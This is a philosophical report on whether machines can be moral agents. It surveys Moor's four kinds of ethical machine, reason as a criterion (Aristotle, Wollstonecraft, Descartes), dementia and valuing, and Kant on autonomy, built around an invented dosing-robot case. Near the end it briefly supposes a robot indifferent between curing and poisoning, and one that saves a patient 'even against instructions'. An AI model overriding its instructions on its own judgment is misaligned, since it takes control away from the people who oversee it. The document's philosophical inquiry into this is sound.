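# Whether Machines Can Be Moral Agents: The Historical Criteria and the Cases They Leave Out

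## What a moral agent is

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers disagree about which other beings qualify, and about whether the defining characteristic is reason, freedom, consciousness or moral feeling. Machines have made this disagreement practical. Suppose a hospital lets a dispensing robot set doses of a blood thinner without a pharmacist checking each one. The robot reads a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms and gives her more than twice the correct dose, and she bleeds to death.

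Who did wrong? The engineers may have, by leaving out a check on units, or the managers, by removing the pharmacist. Possibly everyone took reasonable care and nobody did wrong. Few people would say without hesitation that the robot did. Anyone would blame a careless pharmacist for the same mistake, but nobody would blame lightning for cutting the power to the ward. The robot falls somewhere between the two, and it is hard to say where and why. The case is invented, but incidents with real AI systems raise the same question.

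### Agents, patients and responsibility

An agent is a being that acts, rather than merely moving as a falling rock does. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. Semler (2025) notes in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that minimal accounts, which require only goal-directed behaviour, count bacteria and simple learning programs as agents. On the standard account, an event is an action only if beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Software engineers use "agent" more loosely still, so calling a product an agent does not show that it is a moral agent. Müller (2020) points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that questions of responsibility and rights do not arise for an "artificial moral agent" in this looser sense.

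A moral agent must be an agent, but being an agent is not enough. A toddler who throws a cup because she wants it gone is acting, but Semler denies that toddlers are moral agents, because they do not yet have moral concepts such as wrongness. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Someone who beats a dog for fun wrongs the dog. If the dog bites the postman, people may scold it or tie it up, but they rarely blame it the way they would blame a neighbour who bit him.

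Being morally responsible for an act means being rightly open to praise, blame or a demand to answer for it. This requires more than causing something. A robot's dose can cause a death, just as lightning can cause a power cut, but lightning cannot be morally responsible for the harm it causes.

Philosophers disagree about how the class of moral agents relates to the class of moral patients. Semler (2025), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, lists five possibilities taken from Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders: the classes might share no members, partly overlap or be identical, or either might fall wholly within the other. Kantians, who follow Immanuel Kant in basing morality on rational persons, hold that the classes are identical. They object to cruelty to animals only because it may indirectly harm persons, as Haksar (1998) explains in *Moral agents*. Utilitarians,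 who judge acts by their effects on welfare, count every being with feelings as a patient, so they recognize many patients that are not agents.

Haksar thinks an agent must also be a patient, except in a weak sense of "agent" that includes robots and corporations. Semler sees no obvious reason to rule out an agent that is not a patient. The disagreement matters because someone who assumes that every moral agent must be a patient, and that only beings with feelings can be patients, has excluded every machine without feelings before asking what acting morally requires.

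### One term, several meanings

Part of the difficulty is that philosophers have used the term "moral agent" for things that do not always go together. Semler compares two definitions. Haksar calls moral agents "those expected to meet the demands of morality", and adds that they are accountable, have duties and are open to praise and blame. Semler objects that Haksar leaves it unclear whether a moral agent needs all of these features or only some. Gary Watson, who writes on responsibility, calls moral agents those who "can, to a significant extent, act effectively and competently in moral matters", and adds that they govern themselves and are answerable to others. Semler finds it unclear whether Watson considers self-government and accountability part of what a moral agent is, or only part of what it takes to be a competent one.

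Haksar would probably deny that having duties can be separated from being open to blame. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he infers the second from the first, and Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, likewise treats the connection between duties and accountability as comparatively uncontroversial. But an example later in Haksar's entry casts doubt on that connection. People tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and they may punish it if that does some good. Yet they don't think the child deserves to suffer for the deed in an afterlife, as Stalin might. Haksar accommodates the child by allowing a weaker sense of moral agency alongside the Kantian one, which in effect concedes that the term has more than one meaning.

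A machine can also handle moral matters well without being an appropriate target of blame. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor imagines a machine that distributes aid after a disaster more fairly and efficiently than officials did after Hurricane Katrina. If it did this badly, its owners would repair it, and resenting it would be inappropriate.

Something can do the right thing without doing it for a moral reason. A cash machine pays each customer the exact sum due, as an honest clerk would. The clerk does so because short-changing people is wrong, while the machine does so because engineers built it that way. Moor describes this as the difference between acting according to ethical principles and acting from them.

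Doing wrong is also distinct from being responsible for it. In an example from Semler's thesis, Kanav steals a coworker's dog because someone has coerced him. Most people would excuse Kanav but still call the theft wrong. Semler infers from such cases that some beings might be able to act wrongly without being capable of responsibility at all. One illustration is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who has a serious cognitive impairment, kills without intending to, and grasps, to some extent, that he has done something wrong.

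The inference is open to doubt. Kanav can answer for his thefts in general and has an excuse for this one, but it does not obviously follow that a being that always has an excuse could commit a wrong. Semler replies that it would be strange if a being needed the more sophisticated capacity for responsibility in order to have the simpler capacity to act wrongly. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the capacity to act wrongly is the simpler one, which a critic may well deny. Another critic might say that Lennie is responsible to a lower degree. Semler answers that responsibility comes in degrees, but being open to moral evaluation at all does not.

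This report uses Semler's definition of a moral agent as an entity that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. The definition is demanding enough to exclude a being that has duties but deserves no blame, and a being that reliably does the right thing but not for moral reasons.

### Moor's four kinds of machine

Moor sorted machines into four kinds by how ethics enters into them. Ethical-impact agents are machines that have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. Implicit ethical agents have moral considerations built into their design, usually as safety or security features. Moor's examples are cockpit devices that warn pilots when they fly too near the ground, and cash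 machines that check the balance before paying out. The hospital's robot would also be an implicit ethical agent if its makers had given it a fixed maximum dose.

Explicit ethical agents work with ethical principles themselves, picking out the ethically relevant facts of a situation and finding reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Moor had to use a fictional example, Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. The first law forbids harming a human being. Full ethical agents likewise make ethical judgements over a wide range of situations and can often justify them, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality. Intentionality is the capacity for states, such as beliefs and intentions, that are about something. Moor's prime example of a full ethical agent is a normal adult human.

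The dispute about machines as moral agents concerns full ethical agents. Nobody denies that a watch can have good effects or that a cockpit alarm is there to save lives. Moor advised robot ethicists to aim for explicit ethical agents and thought that their field could progress without settling the question of full ones. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a defence of machine ethics, describes the step from impact to implicit agents as small and the step to explicit agents as much harder, one that roboticists were only then beginning to take. It places a "huge gulf" between explicit and full agents.

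Many people draw a bright line between full ethical agents and lesser kinds, and Moor separates two arguments for it. The first is that only full ethical agents are ethical agents at all, and the second is that no machine can become one. A person can accept either argument and reject the other. For example, someone might hold that a moral agent must be conscious and expect conscious machines within the century, while someone else might be certain that no machine will ever be conscious but think that machines could be moral agents anyway.

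Moor's typology is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) has reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act. But as Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Moor never defines what a moral agent is. This matters because his full ethical agent has consciousness, free will and intentionality, and philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent needs all three. Semler argues that a being without consciousness could satisfy the working definition. If that is right, a machine could be a moral agent without being a full ethical agent in Moor's sense.

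### How to test a criterion

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, say that the debate about machines has focused mainly on whether there are necessary and sufficient conditions for a machine to count as a moral agent, and what they are. A condition is necessary if every moral agent must meet it, and sufficient if anything that meets it is a moral agent.

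The ability to speak is a poor criterion for moral agency, but a clear example. As a necessary condition, it is under-inclusive because it excludes a being that warrants inclusion, such as a woman who has lost her voice to throat surgery. As a sufficient condition, it is over-inclusive because it includes a car's navigation system.

Real candidate criteria are harder to test, partly because there are so few clear cases to test them on. Semler observes that typical adult humans are the only uncontroversial moral agents anyone knows. They have consciousness, reasoning, emotion and language all together. That combination is evidently sufficient for moral agency, but it doesn't follow that each trait is necessary, just as someone who has seen only wooden boats shouldn't conclude that boats must be made of wood.

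A definition can also assume an answer to the question of what can be a moral agent. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Agent*, a glossary entry for students, defines a moral agent as "a person who" can tell right from wrong and be accountable. Unless "person" is read very broadly, this definition excludes animals and machines without argument. Semler rejects "being human" as a criterion on similar grounds, because it excludes every other being without giving a reason.

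A counterexample in which a criterion excludes some being is only as strong as people's confidence that the being is a moral agent. If a critic objects that the Kantian criterion excludes corporations, for example, a Kantian may reply that corporations are at best quasi-moral agents and should be excluded.

### Three ways of leaving someone out

Haksar suggests that people who disagree about whether robots, children, the insane or collectives are moral agents may be applying different standards or may hold different views of the facts. For example, one person denies that robots are moral agents because robots have no inner life. A second agrees that robots have no inner life but doesn't think moral agency requires one. A third thinks moral agency does require an inner life and expects engineers to build robots that have one someday. The first two people disagree about the standard, while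 the first and third could agree about it.

The same distinction applies to exclusions. People misapply a criterion when they exclude someone only because they falsely believe that person fails it. Men long denied women the vote partly on the ground that women lacked rational judgement. That belief was false, and anyone who corrects it can admit women without changing the criterion.

A criterion can also exclude a moral agent because the criterion itself is wrong. Semler's deliberately silly example is "having two eyes". A one-eyed man fails that test, and no further discovery about him will change the result, yet he is a moral agent. The criterion itself is under-inclusive, and the remedy is to replace it.

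Other criteria have no agreed test to establish whether another being meets them. Semler imagines TJ, an extraterrestrial who speaks English and interacts easily with people, but whose inner workings scientists do not yet understand. If moral agency depends on something in TJ that no observation could reveal, nobody will ever know whether TJ is a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders, quoted by Behdadi and Munthe, raise this objection to any criterion that appeals to mental states, because applying it requires privileged access to other minds that nobody can guarantee in practice. Haksar reports a similar objection to the Kantian criterion, that its presuppositions cannot be verified.

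Semler therefore requires that a test be possible, even if no one has yet devised it. This seems right as a rule for making decisions, but it is more doubtful as a rule about what moral agency consists in, because the characteristic that makes something a moral agent may be impossible to detect, just as a poison can kill without being detectable. Still, people cannot use a criterion that is impossible to check to decide a case like TJ's, and they may rely on prejudice instead.

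The philosopher David Gunkel argues that no list of characteristics can settle who counts. Past exclusions support this argument much better if the criteria themselves were faulty than if people misapplied them.

### The hard cases

Theories of moral agency mostly agree about ordinary adults. They come apart over these:

- Young children, who act on purpose before they understand what wrongness is, and older children, whom adults hold to some moral standards but not to all.
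- People with dementia or a severe cognitive impairment, who may have lost, or never had, some of the capacities on the usual lists.
- Psychopaths, who on one plausible account know which acts count as wrong without fully appreciating why that should stop them. The evidence is thin: there are few studies, few of those include clinical psychopaths, and the findings often conflict.
- Autistic adults, whom philosophers discuss alongside psychopaths in arguing over whether moral agency depends on empathy.
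- Nonhuman animals, which most philosophers count as patients only, though a few have argued that some of them are moral agents.
- Corporations, states and bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, of which people say that they ought to do this or that, although a group has no feelings apart from those of its members.
- Machines, including the hospital's robot and any later one that can explain, in good English, why it chose the dose.

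## Reason as the criterion

Reason is the oldest of the proposed criteria. In this debate it means the ability to think about what to do and to act on the result, so a person who is bad at arithmetic may still have plenty of it. Later versions start from the account the Greek philosopher Aristotle gave in *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC. He meant it to help lawmakers, who need to know which acts deserve blame and which deserve pardon when they decide whom to punish and whom to honour.

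### Voluntary action and choice

People praise and blame one another for voluntary acts, and an act can fail to be voluntary because of force or ignorance. Force in the strict sense is rare. When a gale throws a man against a bystander, the cause lies outside him and he contributes nothing. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm, by contrast, moves his own arms and does what any sensible captain would do, though he would never do it in calm weather. Aristotle calls such acts mixed and counts them as closer to voluntary. He takes much the same view of a man who does something shameful because a tyrant is holding his children. That man may deserve pardon if nobody could have withstood the pressure, but there are perhaps some things a person should die rather than do.

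Ignorance excuses an act only when it concerns the particular facts, as when a man mistakes his son for an enemy or kills someone with a drink meant to save him. Not knowing that murder is wrong is no excuse, because that sort of ignorance is what makes people wicked. Ignorance also does not excuse anyone who is to blame for it. Lawmakers doubled the penalty for some offences if the offender was drunk, because he could have stayed sober, and a careless person could likewise have taken care.

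The deadly drink closely resembles the case of the hospital's blood thinner. A pharmacist who misread the patient's weight would have been ignorant of a particular fact, and we would then ask whether she had been careless. Aristotle adds the odd condition that the act counts as involuntary only if she regrets it. Someone who kills by mistake and feels no regret has acted neither voluntarily nor involuntarily, and he labels that person "not voluntary". The robot feels no regret, so the ordinary excuse would not apply to it even if it were the kind of thing that needed one.

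For Aristotle, a voluntary act starts in an agent who knows the relevant facts. Children and animals act voluntarily by this standard, but they lack choice, which he defines as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". A person making a choice starts with an end she wishes for and works backwards through the means until she reaches something she can do at once, which is where she begins to act. Suppose a woman wants her father's fever to come down. He needs a drug, the pharmacy sells it, and the pharmacy shuts at six, so she picks up her car keys. Deliberation covers only the means. In Aristotle's example, a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. Choice therefore requires both a desire for some end and reasoning about how to reach it.

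Aristotle thinks choices reveal character better than actions do. He also thinks people are responsible for their characters, because they form them through repeated actions. A man who cheats often enough becomes unjust. By then he may be unable to stop, but he could once have avoided becoming unjust, just as someone who has thrown a stone cannot take it back but could have chosen not to throw it.

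On Aristotle's account, people can rightly praise and blame voluntary acts, and children and animals act voluntarily. This seems to make children and animals morally responsible, which Aristotle does not appear to have believed. The philosopher Paul Carron reads him as holding that it is apt to praise or blame a child or an animal for what it is doing now, but not to hold it responsible over time. Aristotle may instead have been describing when praise and blame are proper, as they may be in training a dog, without offering a theory of moral responsibility. On either reading, the ability to deliberate is the best candidate in his account for what separates an adult from a toddler or a dog.

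### Slaves and women

Aristotle also used deliberation to rank people. In the *Politics* he argues that slaves, women and children can have virtues such as courage and justice, but not in the way a free man can, because they differ in their power to deliberate. He says the slave lacks the deliberative faculty altogether, the woman has it but "without authority", and the child has it in an undeveloped form. He concludes that a master needs complete virtue, while a slave needs only enough to keep him from failing at his work through cowardice or lack of self-control.

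That view leaves slaves and women some virtue, so it is not quite a denial that they are moral agents. But if choice requires deliberation and slaves have no deliberative faculty, then slaves, like animals, cannot choose.

Nielsen (2015), in *The Constitution of the Soul*, calls Aristotle's claim that women can deliberate but lack deliberative authority puzzling and contentious. It is difficult partly because Aristotle does not explain which kind of authority he means. He may mean that a woman's reasoning fails to govern her own desires, which is a mistaken view of psychology. Or he may mean that the men of a Greek household did not have to heed her reasoning. That may well have been true, but a person whom others ignore can still deliberate and choose.

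Aristotle's remarks about slaves are inconsistent. He denies that they can deliberate, but concedes that they are human and share in reason. He also tells masters to reason with their slaves rather than merely give them orders, because slaves need admonition even more than children do. Admonishing someone makes sense only if they can understand a reason and act on it, and anyone who can do that has at least some power to deliberate.

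There was also no way to check who was a natural slave. Aristotle admits that nature often gives slaves the bodies of free men, and that nobody can see the quality of a soul. He knew that people became slaves by losing wars, and that Greeks disliked calling other Greeks slaves but readily used the word for foreigners. So the people who decided who lacked the deliberative faculty had no test for it, and they had a strong interest in deciding that others lacked it.

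### Wollstonecraft's argument from the same criterion

More than two thousand years later, the English writer Mary Wollstonecraft (1792), in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, used the same criterion to argue for women's inclusion. She was replying to the French statesman Talleyrand, who agreed that girls should go to school with boys, but only until age eight.

Wollstonecraft starts from premises that she expects her opponents to grant. Reason raises human beings above animals, virtue raises one being above another, and virtue comes from exercising reason. People have passions so that, by struggling with them, they may gain a kind of knowledge that animals never have. She then applies these premises to the writers of her day. They agree that "improvable reason" distinguishes humanity, yet they write about women "only considered as females" and not as members of the human species. If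 women are human, they have the capacity for reason, and whoever denies them the chance to exercise it also denies them the means to become virtuous.

Because reason is improvable, it grows with use and will look weak in anyone who has had little chance to use it. Wollstonecraft had plenty of male examples. Common soldiers move at their officers' command and scarcely know or care why. A poor curate learns to respect his rector's opinions if he hopes for promotion. She concludes that any profession built on steep ranks of subordination damages the morals of the people in it. Nobody infers from this that soldiers and curates were born without reason, and defenders of the existing arrangements had no better grounds for inferring it about women who seemed frivolous or ignorant.

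In the cases of women and slaves, people misapplied the criterion of reason, and the criterion itself was not at fault. Aristotle was mistaken about the facts, and Wollstonecraft corrected his mistake about women while keeping his criterion.

A critic could object that this is too lenient on the criterion. Free men claimed the capacity to reason for themselves, decided what would count as evidence of it in others, and kept the others from the schooling that would have produced the evidence. With a word as vague as "authority", they could have excluded almost anyone. This history is good grounds for distrusting confident verdicts about who lacks reason, particularly from people who profit by them. But misapplying a criterion doesn't show that it is wrong, just as a false accusation of theft doesn't show that theft is wrongly defined, so the history gives us little reason to think that something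 other than reason makes a being a moral agent.

### Descartes's two tests

In the fifth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes argued that living bodies are machines, made by God and far better arranged than anything a craftsman could build. He held that much of what they do needs no thought. A severed head, for example, may go on biting the earth for a moment. He also claimed that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape from a real ape. He concluded that animals have no reason and that their behaviour comes entirely from the arrangement of their parts. Philosophers call this the doctrine of the beast-machine.

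A machine in human shape, he thought, would give itself away, either in conversation or by its lack of versatility.

The conversation test is whether a machine or animal can reply appropriately to whatever anyone says to it. Descartes accepted that a machine could speak. It might ask what you wanted when touched in one place and cry out that it was hurt when touched in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in enough different ways to pass this test, as even the dullest human being can. Parrots and magpies pronounce words without showing that they understand them, but people born deaf and unable to speak invent signs to make themselves understood. A lack of the right organs therefore doesn't explain why animals fail the test.

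The versatility test is whether something can act well in every kind of situation. Descartes argued that a machine might match or surpass people at many tasks, but would eventually fail at something in a way that showed it had not been acting from knowledge. He wrote that reason is a universal instrument that serves on every occasion, whereas a mechanism needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action. He concluded that no machine could hold enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life. He also argued that an animal's superior skill at one task does not show that it has a mind, any more than a clock's accuracy does.

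Descartes meant the conversation test to show whether a speaker has thoughts to express, and the versatility test to show whether an agent knows what it is doing. He also used both to support a religious conclusion. If matter cannot produce reason, God must have created the rational soul separately, and the soul need not die with the body.

Descartes used both tests only to identify what lacks reason. He does not discuss what to conclude about a machine that passes, because he thought that no such machine was possible in practice. Inferring reason from a pass requires the premise that only reason could produce the performance. He based that premise on an estimate of what machinery could do, which has held up poorly now that a single computer can run any number of programs and language models can converse on almost any subject. A machine that passes may have reason, or passing may never have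 required reason, and the performance alone is not enough to tell which.

Failure is also weaker evidence than Descartes supposed. The hospital's robot seems to fail the versatility test as he predicted. It may have measured thousands of doses more exactly than any pharmacist could, and then it accepted a weight that was obviously wrong for the slight woman in the bed. But tired pharmacists also mistake pounds for kilograms, and nobody concludes from this that they are machines. A pattern of such failures would count against the robot, especially if it continued after someone had pointed them out.

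A machine that passed both tests and did have reason might still not be a moral agent. A skilled confidence trickster can reply to anything his victims say and adapt to any situation, but those abilities don't show that he ever acts for a moral reason. Most people would consider him a moral agent, so something else about him must help to make him one, such as his ability to understand that he is cheating people and to stop.

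Some people with profound cognitive disabilities never use words or signs, so by Descartes's language test they would have no more reason than an ape. He was plainly trying to avoid that conclusion, but he wrongly claimed that everyone, however limited, can put words together and make their thoughts understood.

### Infants, children and people with cognitive disabilities

Wollstonecraft's reply does not help people who really do lack the capacity. Infants, people born with severe cognitive impairments and people with advanced dementia cannot make their own decisions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* remarks that pretending they can does them no favour. Critics of reason as a criterion often cite these cases, so it matters which claim the cases are meant to refute.

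Almost nobody thinks a baby does wrong when she pulls out her grandfather's oxygen tube, or that a man with a profound cognitive disability does wrong when he knocks over a nurse. A criterion that denies they are moral agents is therefore not too narrow for excluding them. The criterion does go wrong if someone also uses it to decide who can be wronged, because then nobody could wrong the baby or the man, which is monstrous. Kantians are exposed to this objection because they equate moral agents with moral patients, those who can be wronged. Someone who takes reason as the mark of agents alone can say that the baby and the man are patients but not agents.

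Slightly older children are harder to classify. A two-year-old who drags a chair to the cupboard and climbs on it to reach the biscuits has wanted something, worked out how to get it and acted. That looks like choice as Aristotle defined it, though he said that children have no share in choice. Chimpanzees that strip a twig and fish for termites with it seem to choose as well. Either Aristotle underrated children and animals, or by deliberation he meant more than finding a way to get what one wants.

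The richer reading is more plausible as an account of moral agency. On that reading, a person who deliberates can ask whether the biscuits she wants are worth the trouble they will cause, or whether they belong to her sister. Most children can do this at ten but not at two. But this reading requires more than skill at finding means, and anyone who defends it has to explain what the extra ability is.

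Part of the answer may be having things that one values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* considers a child or a mildly impaired adult who is not competent to choose between medical treatments because she cannot follow their consequences. She may still love dancing or painting, or be deeply attached to particular people, and the treatments may affect these differently. The entry describes such concerns as starting points from which someone else could work out a decision on her behalf. Infants and people with more severe brain damage lack such concerns.

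### Dementia and the capacity to value

Alzheimer's disease can separate the starting points of reasoning from the steps that normally follow them. The philosophical debate about this began with a practical problem. A woman who prizes her intellect signs a document refusing any treatment that would prolong her life if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia, no longer cares about her intellect, and enjoys music and her garden. If she catches pneumonia, should her doctors follow the document?

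The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought her earlier wishes should prevail. He distinguished two kinds of interest, as *Eudaimonia and well-being* explains. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, such as eating when hungry. Critical interests include the plans that give a life its overall shape. Dworkin held that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost autonomy, which he defined as the ability to act from genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self.

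In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) disputes both claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that Dworkin's definition of autonomy conflates the ability to value, which means having convictions about what matters, with the ability to put those convictions into practice in a complicated world. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may firmly believe that family ties matter and that helping others is good, but her short-term memory is too poor for her to work out how to visit her son or whom to help. Jaworska argues that the woman is still a valuer, that valuing does not require her to keep her whole life in view, and that her present values should therefore guide her care, with other people doing the planning.

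One of Jaworska's cases, from a study by the psychologist Steven Sabat, is a patient who took part in research on Alzheimer's disease. The patient said she was willing to do it if it could help her and others.

Karin Jongsma and colleagues doubt that remarks like this express values. As *The problem of value change* (2024) reports, they argue that people with dementia have wishes, which come and go from moment to moment, but probably not values, which a person develops, reflects on and adjusts over time. The paper replies that this definition of valuing is too demanding, and that people with memory impairments can still judge what is best for them. The reply seems right about the definition, though it leaves open how many patients have values. A patient who volunteers once and soon forgets it may have expressed a passing wish. But if she volunteers every time someone asks, gives the same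 reason and is upset when the researchers turn her away, that seems enough to show that she values taking part.

Jaworska's conclusion about whose wishes should govern is more contentious than her point about valuing. *Remaining True to Ourselves* objects that a person's past values can still count even while that person can value other things. Walker and McMillan (2017), in *Memory, identity and dementia*, think that Dworkin and Jaworska are each partly right, and that telling whether a decision fits a person's identity may be harder than either supposes.

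All of these writers are discussing how to treat the patient, not whether she can act rightly or wrongly, but Jaworska's distinction bears on that question too. The research volunteer acts for a moral reason when she agrees to help, and people can sincerely thank her for it. If she then misses her appointment, nobody should blame her, because she could not have kept it in mind. In Aristotle's terms, she still wishes for a good end, but her reasoning about means has failed. A criterion based only on that reasoning would put her on a level with the infant and leave out most of the abilities she still has.

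### Does agency come in degrees?

A defender of reason can reply that agency comes in degrees. A four-year-old has a little of it, a ten-year-old has more, most adults have it in full, and a person with Alzheimer's disease loses it gradually. If so, the hard cases fall in the middle of the scale. This fits the way people bring up children. Parents scold a four-year-old for hitting, but they expect a ten-year-old to know better and to apologise. It also fits medical practice, since a patient who cannot weigh up a complex operation may still be able to decide about everyday matters.

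A single scale doesn't describe the research volunteer with dementia well, though. She may understand better than any ten-year-old why it is good to help strangers, yet be far worse than a ten-year-old at getting to the clinic. Averaging the two abilities would not help anyone decide whether to thank or blame her. Translations of the *Politics* differ on a similar point. In an older English version, Aristotle claims that slaves, women and children possess the parts of the soul "in different degrees", where Nielsen has "in different ways". Whatever Aristotle meant, "ways" describes dementia better, because dementia can impair one ability much more than another.

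The scale also gives strange results for ordinary adults. If more reason made someone more of a moral agent, a brilliant barrister would be more of one than a slow-witted farmhand, and his lies would be worse for that reason alone, which hardly anyone believes. People generally treat adults as equally answerable once they have enough understanding, however clever they are. A defender of the scale therefore has to set a level above which more reason doesn't make someone more of a moral agent.

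He also needs a minimum threshold for moral agency. Without one, a crow that bends a wire to reach food is a moral agent to a very slight degree, and so is a chess program. To set the threshold, he has to say what a being must have to count as a moral agent at all, which is the question the criterion was supposed to answer. It is sensible to think in degrees about how much responsibility a child or a patient bears for a particular act, but that doesn't explain why a ten-year-old bears some and a chess program bears none.

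### A machine that reasons well and cares about nothing

The research volunteer has good ends but cannot work out the means. A machine might have the opposite condition. A later model of the dispensing robot might check its units, detect when a recorded weight does not match the patient, plan around a power cut and explain every dose in good English, yet not care whether the patient lives. If the hospital told it to poison her, it would plan that just as well, and if someone switched it off halfway through, it would not lose anything it wanted.

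If reason is the ability to reply appropriately and cope with any situation, this robot has reason, though such a machine would have surprised Descartes. If reason is sufficient for moral agency, the robot is also a moral agent. Many people would call that criterion too broad, because the robot is indifferent between curing the patient and killing her.

Aristotle's account seems to exclude this robot from moral agency. He defines choice as deliberate desire, and the robot deliberates without desiring anything. The hospital's staff have the goal of healing the patient, and the robot works out the means for them. In the *Politics*, Aristotle imagined shuttles that would weave by themselves, so that masters would no longer need slaves. He thought of such shuttles as better tools, and on his account the robot would also be a tool.

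An engineer might answer that the robot does have a desire, because its programming directs all its planning towards the patient's recovery. If a desire is any internal state that steers behaviour towards an outcome, the engineer is right, but then a chess program desires to win, and requiring desire excludes very little. If desiring something means that it matters to you whether it happens, the robot has no desires and cannot choose. Although it reasons better than the pharmacist does, it is then disqualified because it lacks desire, which Aristotle could take for granted in every creature he discussed.

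One could still argue that reason alone is enough because it can supply ends as well as means, and Immanuel Kant held a version of this view. A good enough reasoner would then see that the patient's death would be bad and would act to prevent it for that reason. Aristotle's claim that nobody deliberates about ends counts against this, though he may have been wrong. If the robot concluded that her death would be bad but this made no difference to what it did, the conclusion would be one more true statement in its memory, like her weight. But it would no longer be obvious that the robot cared about nothing if the conclusion reliably led it to save her, even against instructions.

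## Freedom and self-government as the criterion

Kant thought that reason alone, without any desire, could move someone to act. He called a will with this power autonomous, from the Greek words for "self" and "law". Engineers use the word more loosely, to describe a robot that works without step-by-step human control. The hospital's robot has this operating autonomy whenever it sets a dose with no pharmacist watching. A robot could work this way for years without having moral autonomy, which means governing oneself by principles one endorses.

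### A will that gives itself the law

Kant's argument appears in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), in a passage on autonomy headed *The concept of freedom is the key to the explanation*. He starts by describing the will as a rational being's power to cause things. Things without reason act only when something outside them sets them going, as wind moves a branch. A will is free if it can act without an outside cause determining what it does.

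Kant admits that this defines a free will only by what it lacks. To define it positively, he points out that causes work by laws. He thinks a will that followed no law would be an absurdity, presumably because its acts would be accidents. But a will that followed a law from outside would not be free. He concludes that a free will must be a law to itself, which is what he means by autonomy.

A maxim is the rule behind an action, and Kant holds that a free will acts only on maxims that it could also want as universal laws. Suppose a pharmacist has misread a patient's weight and considers altering the record. Her maxim would be to falsify records whenever the truth might get her fired. If everybody did that, nobody would trust records and altering one would be pointless, so she cannot act on this maxim and also want everybody to follow it. The requirement that maxims pass this test is the categorical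 imperative, Kant's basic principle of morality, and altering the record would break it. He concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are one and the same".

Autonomy makes the pharmacist accountable because her own reason gives her the rule against falsifying records, so she cannot object that someone else imposed it on her. She also cannot excuse falsifying a record by saying that fear for her job made her do it. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant holds that an incentive can determine a person's will only if she has adopted it into her maxim. If she falsifies the record out of fear, she has herself made it her rule to put her job first.

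Kant can hold that a free will is the same thing as a will under moral laws and still allow that people do wrong freely. A person can be under a law without obeying it, and Kant's wrongdoer freely adopts a maxim that she knows is contrary to the law.

The step from a self-given law to morality is harder to defend. A ruthless businessman may follow one principle all his life, to put himself first, and he seems to govern himself well. Kant would answer that the businessman takes his aims from desires nature gave him, and so lets something other than himself govern him. That answer works only if a person's desires count as outside influences, which is hard to believe of a father's wish for his children to be happy.

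### Being rational and being accountable

In the same book, Kant distinguishes three predispositions in human nature. Animality covers self-preservation, reproduction and the urge for company, none of which requires reason. Humanity, in his special sense, requires reason because it involves judging one's own happiness by comparison with other people's. It gives rise to ambition and, at its worst, to envy and spite. Personality is the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient motive in itself. It is the only one of the three that Kant connects with accountability.

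Kant insists that personality is not already part of humanity. He explains in a footnote that a being might reason superbly about how to get the most of what it wanted without ever suspecting that a moral law commanded it absolutely. This is a fairly good description of the robot that plans a cure or a poisoning with equal skill. Kant thought that reason can supply ends, but he did not think that every reasoner's reason does so, and he would not have accepted skill at reasoning as sufficient for moral agency.

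Kant's criterion is hard to apply. He says that a person of good morals and a morally good person need not differ in conduct. Similarly, a robot that respected the moral law might behave exactly like one that did not. An engineer could look inside both robots, but Kant does not explain what respect for the moral law would look like in a circuit or a brain.

### The turnspit and the mechanical duck

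Accountability also requires that the wrongdoer could have acted otherwise. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant considers a man who commits a theft. Under the moral law he ought not to have stolen, which implies that he could have refrained. Yet the theft, like every event in time, followed necessarily from earlier causes, which he had no power to change.

Some philosophers tried to get round this by calling an act free when its causes lie inside the agent. On this view, the thief acted freely because his own ideas and desires, not an outside force, made him steal. Kant calls this a "wretched subterfuge", since the hands of a clock also move without anyone pushing them. If the thief's thoughts followed necessarily from earlier thoughts, and those from still earlier events, it makes no difference that some of the causes were in his mind. He would have only the freedom of a turnspit,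 a device that turned meat over the fire by itself once wound up.

The turnspit has a very simple kind of operating autonomy, and Kant denies that adding thought would make it free. He imagines a man who is really an automaton, like the mechanical flute player and the duck that appeared to eat and digest grain, both built by the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson in the 1730s. If God had wound this man up, self-consciousness would make him a thinking automaton, but his sense of acting spontaneously would be a delusion, because the ultimate cause of his movements would lie "in a foreign hand".

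Kant avoids the conclusion that natural causes leave no one free by distinguishing people as they appear from people as they are in themselves. He holds that time and natural causes belong only to appearances. Someone who knew all of a man's motives and circumstances could therefore predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse, but the man would still be free, because his whole character as it appears in time results from a choice outside time.

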